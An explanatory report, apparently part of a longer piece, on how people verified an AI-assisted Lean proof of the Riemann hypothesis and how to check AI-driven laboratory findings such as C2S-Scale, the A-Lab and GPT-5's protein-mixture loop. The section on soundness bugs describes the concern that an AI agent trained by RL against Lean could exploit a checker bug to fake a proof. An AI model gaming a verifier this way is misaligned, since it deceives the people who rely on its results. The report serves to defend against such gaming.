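This means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because writing a statement doesn't require proving it.

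Anyone who tried to prove this version would eventually notice the mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy, as in Sonny's files, is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so nobody could have adapted it to suit Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The same project proved a known theorem about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, which is some evidence that its definitions are correct. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the negative even numbers because they are well-known zeros outside the critical strip. It excludes 1 because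 the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return something for every input. The formal version writes the negative even numbers as −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. The natural numbers need to include 0 here, because if they started at 1, −2 would not be excluded and the statement would be false.

A further test combined the proof with an existing formalization of Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but uses only the sum of a number's divisors. Under the inequality, this sum is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n) for every n above 5,040. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the combined result also passed the checks. If a mistake in Mathlib had made its version of the hypothesis much too weak,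 that version would probably not have implied the inequality.

Other theorems are much harder to state in Lean. Axiom's recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it.

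Alpöge's library contains four other theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences. Many mathematicians use the name for a broader claim that also covers other families of L-functions, which Alpöge has not proved. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. For the generalized one, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why the formal versions express the intended claims. All five theorems passed the same machine checks, so the evidence that the generalized proof is valid is equally good, but the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib have not vouched for the wording of its statement.

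### Does the code compile?

Compiling a library this large takes substantial work. Alpöge's code is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had run the code in isolation on his own computer because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

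Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the Riemann proof on the day of its release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the library's separate files, compiled without errors. He also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and gotten the same exported proof.

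These repeated builds were especially valuable because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement, and the company could benefit from good news.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` could in principle state something other than the Riemann hypothesis, so members of the Lean community wrote a reference file that imports only Mathlib and contains the intended statement with a placeholder instead of a proof. Two programs, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library has exactly the same statement as the one in the reference file.

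Sonny's altered plus sign would fail this test because the reference file would use the ordinary one. The test wouldn't detect a mistake in the reference file itself, so someone still has to read the statement first.

The proof could also have relied on an extra assumption. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and for all five theorems Sutherland found only the three standard ones, which mathematicians use routinely. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets equivalent objects count as equal. If Claude had left any step of the proof unfinished, Lean would have listed the placeholder for that step as a fourth axiom.

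### Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug?

A soundness bug in the kernel would let it accept a proof of something false, such as 0 = 1, and any other statement could then be proved from that. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by the real part of s minus 1/2 shows that the real part of s equals 1/2, for every complex number s. An AI system that found a soundness bug could therefore "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines.

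Lean had a soundness bug of this kind in the summer of 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers that year, after AI models became very good at finding them. People worried that an AI agent might look for a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked, but the worry is reasonable because RL with Lean as the verifier would reward exploiting a bug as much as writing a valid proof.

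Lean's developers have long recommended exporting important proofs and running them through several checkers written by different people. Checkers with separate code are unlikely to have the same bug. But they all implement the same logic, so if that logic allowed a proof of 0 = 1, they could all accept it.

Breitner wanted a checker that would rule out both problems. His first design, which he began in July, translated each Lean expression into a set and justified every step in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. For example, if it simplified 2 + 2 to 4, it also had to prove that both expressions stood for the same set. This took too much work on large proofs, so he abandoned it.

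He then created con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This proof covers every file in advance, so con-leche doesn't have to produce a new justification at each step. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the computer runs the program correctly.

On the day of the release, con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, accepted the export in about 28 minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, checked the 175,187 compiled modules one at a time. It accepted all but five, on which it ran out of its allotted steps, and accepted those five after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and nanoda read an exported file that contains only the proof, not the program that produced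 it, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with either checker.

The reports differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had, but Maier wrote that the run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. The gap in the checking was small, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately, and a shorter version of the proof soon closed it.

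### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and all six kernels in the test, including Lean's own, accepted it.

Even the readable edition is less than 2% as long as the original, so nearly all of the first 17 million lines were unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected. He wrote in his note that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought inappropriate to publish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages and reports that he later called the higher figure a joke.

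Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has started writing an explanation for human readers with Claude, Codex and Gemini, limited to the zeta function. The first draft, from the day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements but does not prove any of them outright. The missing steps are in the Lean code, and so far only computers have checked them.

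Lean has not checked Rubinstein's text, which could differ from the Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, according to the summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People will therefore need to check any written account of the Riemann proof separately.

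### Correct before anyone understands it

On the day of the release, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The first was a readable proof that a fluid without viscosity can develop infinite speeds with no outside force. Alpöge and two other mathematicians wrote it with heavy AI assistance, and it also has a Lean version, which shows that a computer-checked proof can be readable. The second was a proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, without the external force used in OpenAI's solution. Its general strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. Tao ranked the Riemann proof last. His first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields, and he expected it to take some time to digest.

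Aaronson thinks it will probably take years. He writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He also expected the proof to stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction.

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it is true, just as a chess player can benefit from a computer's best move without knowing why it works. According to Maier, thousands of published results assumed the hypothesis. Those that needed only the versions in Alpöge's library no longer depend on an assumption.

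But Aaronson says OpenAI's October theorem already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. If he is right, much of the new proof's value must lie in its methods, and nobody can apply those to another problem without understanding them.

Tao had raised a similar concern on 3 September about the Navier–Stokes problem. He argued that its solution would change little in practice, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. The Riemann proof is a test of this fear. If a few people can turn the code into a theory that others build on, it will hardly matter that the proof was shown to be correct before people understood it.

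Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that the proof is very useful or innovative, and notes that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it, which is unsurprising two days after the release. Nobody doubts that the theorem is new, but finding out which of the proof's ideas are new will take longer. Rubinstein's second draft lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which should help separate what Claude and Alpöge added from what they took from the literature.

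The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not recognized the result as of 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

### Who proved it

Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it throughout. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reports the opposite view from social media, that Claude proved the hypothesis and Alpöge only started the process.

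By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and found the simplified setting, and Claude then supplied dozens of ideas that amazed him. This fits neither view very well. According to Maier, Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he cannot have dictated them. But it doesn't follow that Claude would have found the proof without the start he gave it.

The failed attempt in August is the closest available comparison, but it doesn't show why the November attempt succeeded. By November, Anthropic may have had a stronger model, Alpöge was guiding the work, and OpenAI had published its October result. Any of these could explain the success. A fair test would be to run the November model on the same problem with the same literature but without Alpöge's guidance, though this still would not separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of the model's training.

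### A 940-page draft

On the day that Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. Only human readers had checked the draft at first, including Brian Conrad, who had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they had found in the proof with the help of AI models. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready. His approach may still be right. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a serious gap, which he and Taylor repaired in about a year.

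## Laboratory findings, where the check is an experiment

Anyone can download a Lean proof and rerun the check, often in minutes, with the same result. A laboratory experiment can take days, costs money, and gives slightly different measurements each time. AI systems therefore get fewer and less reliable rewards from experiments, and people can be less sure of the findings.

### Few rewards, and noisy ones

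TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at a problem for about $500. The A-Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory in California, ran 21 experiments a day in 2023. At that pace, 25,600 experiments would take more than three years and, even at $10 each, would cost $256,000.

Developers therefore often train against a proxy, a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that they hope tracks the real aim. The benchmark for single-cell denoising was one such proxy. *Discovering Out-of-Distribution Superconductors via Reinforcement Learning and Model Merging* (Tung, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train models that design superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. The reward came from a neural network that predicts this temperature, so nobody had to make the materials. But the project was looking for materials unlike those in the network's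 training data, and such predictors are least reliable for unfamiliar materials.

Real measurements avoid this problem but add noise. Suppose a team tests 1,000 drugs that have no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The best of the 1,000 will typically seem to raise the measured quantity by about 32%, even though no program has exploited a flaw in the test. If the team measures every drug four times and takes the average, the error halves and the best drug seems to add about 16%, but the screen requires four times as many measurements.

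Measurement noise also affects training. If all 16 attempts in a group are equally good, GRPO, the RL algorithm described earlier, still reinforces whichever ones measured better by chance. These random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, but a laboratory may only be able to run a few dozen.

### A drug that needs interferon

In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced that a language model, C2S-Scale, had predicted a previously unknown effect of a drug and that tests on living cells had confirmed it. *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) represents each cell as a "cell sentence" such as "MALAT1 TMSB4X B2M", which lists the cell's genes from most to least active. The researchers trained models with up to 27 billion weights on more than 50 million human and mouse cells and on related scientific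 text. To predict a drug's effect, a model writes a new sentence for the treated cell.

The drug search targeted cancer. In a process called antigen presentation, cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC-I, and immune cells attack cells that display abnormal fragments. Many tumours display too few fragments for the immune system to notice them. Interferon, a signalling protein, increases antigen presentation. The team wanted a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal but do nothing without one.

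*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) reports a simulation of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, using data from patient samples with low levels of interferon and from isolated cell lines with no immune cells. Of the drugs that the model highlighted, 10% to 30% already had a known link to the effect. That is some evidence that the screen works, although the model could have learned those links from its training text. One surprising candidate was silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2. The model predicted that it would increase antigen presentation strongly in the first setting and little or not at all in the second.

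The team then measured MHC-I on human neuroendocrine cells, a type that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. Together they increased antigen presentation by roughly 50%. If the two effects were unrelated, the combination would have done about as much as interferon alone, so the larger increase means that the drug changes how cells respond to interferon.

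The size of the effect is less certain. Bhakthan, in *Cell2Sentence C2S*, an AI-generated summary of the October preprint, lists increases from 13.6% to 37.3%, depending on the dose, the cells and the type of interferon. These figures could agree with Google's if they are measured against interferon alone and Google's is measured against untreated cells. For example, if interferon alone produces a 10% increase and the drug then raises the result by 37.3%, the total increase is 51%.

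Biologists already knew much of the background. *Downregulation of MHC-I expression is prevalent but reversible in Merkel cell carcinoma* had reported that several available treatments, including interferon, can restore MHC-I in a neuroendocrine skin cancer. *Protein kinase CK2α is overexpressed in classical hodgkin lymphoma* had found that silmitasertib lowers PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours resist immune cells. According to Azizi and Perozzi, nobody had reported that silmitasertib increases MHC-I. The discovery is therefore fairly narrow, but it seems to be new.

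The team confirmed the effect several times, and *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B*, a summary of the paper, mentions two human cell models. No other laboratory appears to have published a repeat. Cells in a dish can't show whether a patient's immune system would attack the tumour. Google's announcement gives laboratory results for only one drug, so it doesn't show how often the model's surprising predictions are right.

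### Where C2S-Scale used reinforcement learning

The cell experiment was not a reward. Rizvi and colleagues used GRPO earlier, on two kinds of task with recorded answers.

In the first training task, the model answered questions that GPT-4.5 had written from published papers. The reward measured how closely the model's answer resembled the reference answer. This is a weak proxy for correctness, because "the drug raises antigen presentation" and "the drug lowers antigen presentation" have opposite meanings but almost the same text.

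The second task was predicting how cells respond to drugs and to signalling proteins. The reward measured how well predictions agreed with existing data on a chosen set of genes, either those involved in cell death or those that respond to interferon. GRPO improved predictions for drugs outside the training set in models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. According to Bhakthan's summary, one measure, the agreement between predicted and true rankings, improved by 9.2% for the smaller model and 4.9% for the larger one.

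Training on interferon genes may well have helped with a search for drugs that amplify interferon. In the abstract of their revised paper, Rizvi and colleagues attribute strong predictions to RL fine-tuning and say that this strength "directly enabled" the drug screen. But van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-2-27B*, which describes the released 27-billion-weight model, mentions only instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. The evidence that scale mattered is more direct, since Azizi and Perozzi report that smaller models could not pick out the interferon-dependent effect. To find out what RL added, the team would have to run the same screen with the 27-billion-weight model before and after GRPO.

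### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

The A-Lab is the best-known case of an automated laboratory whose own check was disputed, though it was not trained by RL. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, chose recipes for inorganic powders, had robots make them and interpreted the results. It used calculations, published recipes, machine learning and active learning, which uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. The targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and the paper reports that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 (71%) in 17 days.

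It identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on the spacing of the layers. Software compares this pattern with the one calculated for the target material.

A sample's X-ray pattern can closely match the one predicted for a new compound even when the sample is a known material. For example, a calculation may predict a compound in which iron and chromium atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. In the real sample, the two elements may be mixed at random over the same positions, and chemists may have known that disordered material for decades. The ordered version's pattern would have a few extra peaks, but these are very faint because iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally. A program that tests only for the ordered version can easily report that the new compound was made.

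Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's results and argued that the predictions had neglected this kind of disorder. Chemistry World reported their conclusion that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied with further evidence that the samples contained the right elements. This helps, but a mixture of two known compounds can contain the same elements. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the diffraction patterns. He also said the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do.

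More than two years after the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2026) acknowledging that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The team also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged 4 inconclusive, which lowers the success rate from 71% to a little over 60%.

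After the correction, the A-Lab still has a respectable result in automated synthesis, but the correction doesn't establish that any of the 36 compounds was new to science. Showing that would require a search of earlier work, as it did with the Erdős problems. If the laboratory's own verifier wrongly accepted any of the four inconclusive results, RL with that verifier would have reinforced the error.

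### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

The best-documented laboratory loop of 2026 connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. The test protein fluoresces green, so the robots could estimate how much of it a mixture had produced from how brightly the mixture glowed.

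In the loop that R&D World describes, GPT-5 analysed the data, formed hypotheses and sent new designs to the laboratory, where robots mixed and incubated the ingredients, measured the fluorescence and returned the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, in six rounds over about six months. At that rate, TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts would take a little over four months, so a large automated laboratory can come close to the number of attempts that RL on a single problem has used. But because the results arrived in only six batches, GPT-5 had few chances to revise its designs in response to them.

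*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports that the best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram. This is 40% below the previous record, which implies an earlier cost of about $700. Protein per litre also rose by 27%. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein in it, so the new cost per litre must be 0.6 × 1.27, or about 76%, of the old one. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from cheaper mixtures and half from higher yields.

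The record came three rounds after OpenAI and Ginkgo gave GPT-5 a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. The papers may have supplied some of the key ideas, so it is hard to tell how much the laboratory's feedback contributed.

The loop described in the paper's abstract runs from designing experiments to generating new hypotheses and doesn't include retraining the model. GPT-5 seems to have used the results only as data to analyse, so this was a search like AlphaEvolve's, with robots in place of a scoring program. RL could have contributed through GPT-5's earlier training.

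Two start-ups, Periodic Labs and Radical AI, plan to use physical experiments as the RL signal, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Periodic's main goal is a superconductor that works at high temperatures. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company points out that its laboratories will also produce negative results, which scientists seldom publish. These could be particularly useful for RL, since GRPO also learns from failed attempts. Neither account reports a discovery so far.

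### Checks for experimental findings

A team can make an experiment more convincing by first recording its prediction, including the drug, the cells, the dose, the measurement and the size of effect that would count as success. If a team tests five useless drugs at three doses, with two types of interferon and in two kinds of cell, it makes 60 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about three will look like discoveries. Without a recorded prediction, the team could sincerely report the best one as what the model had predicted. First Proof's organizers posted encrypted answers before anyone tried their questions, and a laboratory could post encrypted predictions before running its experiment. Google announced the silmitasertib prediction and the test result together, so outsiders have to trust that the prediction came first.

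Held-out experiments, whose results played no part in the search, remove the advantage that luck gives to the best of many candidates. For the protein mixtures, this means remaking the winning mixture on fresh plates next to the previous record-holder, and trying it with other proteins, since a mixture tuned for the green protein may not suit them. C2S-Scale's test on an unseen cell type was a held-out experiment.

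Controls should test the model's choice of drug as well as the drug itself. The three treatments in the silmitasertib experiment show that the drug and interferon act together, but they don't show that the model is better than chance at picking such drugs. To find out, the team could test the model's top ten drugs and ten random ones, without telling the people who take the measurements which are which. Even that trial would be small. If six of the 20 drugs worked, at least five of them would be among the model's ten about 7% of the time by chance alone.

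Replication by another laboratory protects against errors that the first laboratory would repeat, such as those caused by a contaminated batch of cells. Suppose that 1 in 20 of a model's surprising predictions is true, and that an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true predictions and 5% of false ones. After one positive result, a prediction has a 46% chance of being true. A second, independent positive result raises that chance to 93%. A second positive result from the same cells and equipment raises it less, because the same error could have produced both results.

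Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a laboratory trying to replicate a result has to work out details the original paper left vague. They built Replica, a set of tasks that trains AI systems by having them replicate papers, with a reward based on automatically generated rubrics. This could make replication cheaper, but a rubric is a proxy, so a high score is weaker evidence than a second set of measurements.

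None of these checks shows that the AI system was needed. To show that, a team has to give a simple optimizer the same number of experiments. In the protein project, a standard statistical program could have chosen each new batch of mixtures by fitting a curve to the earlier results, again testing 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The published comparison is with the previous record, which doesn't show how such a program would have done with the same robots. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News raised a similar doubt about C2S-Scale, asking whether a simple linear model of gene activity would also have picked out silmitasertib.

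If Periodic or Radical does train a model on laboratory results, the natural comparison is with a frozen copy of the same model that can read the same results. On mathematical problems, a frozen model with written notes has matched or beaten test-time training. To tell a real difference from noise, a laboratory would have to pay for experiments with both models and repeat each set several times.
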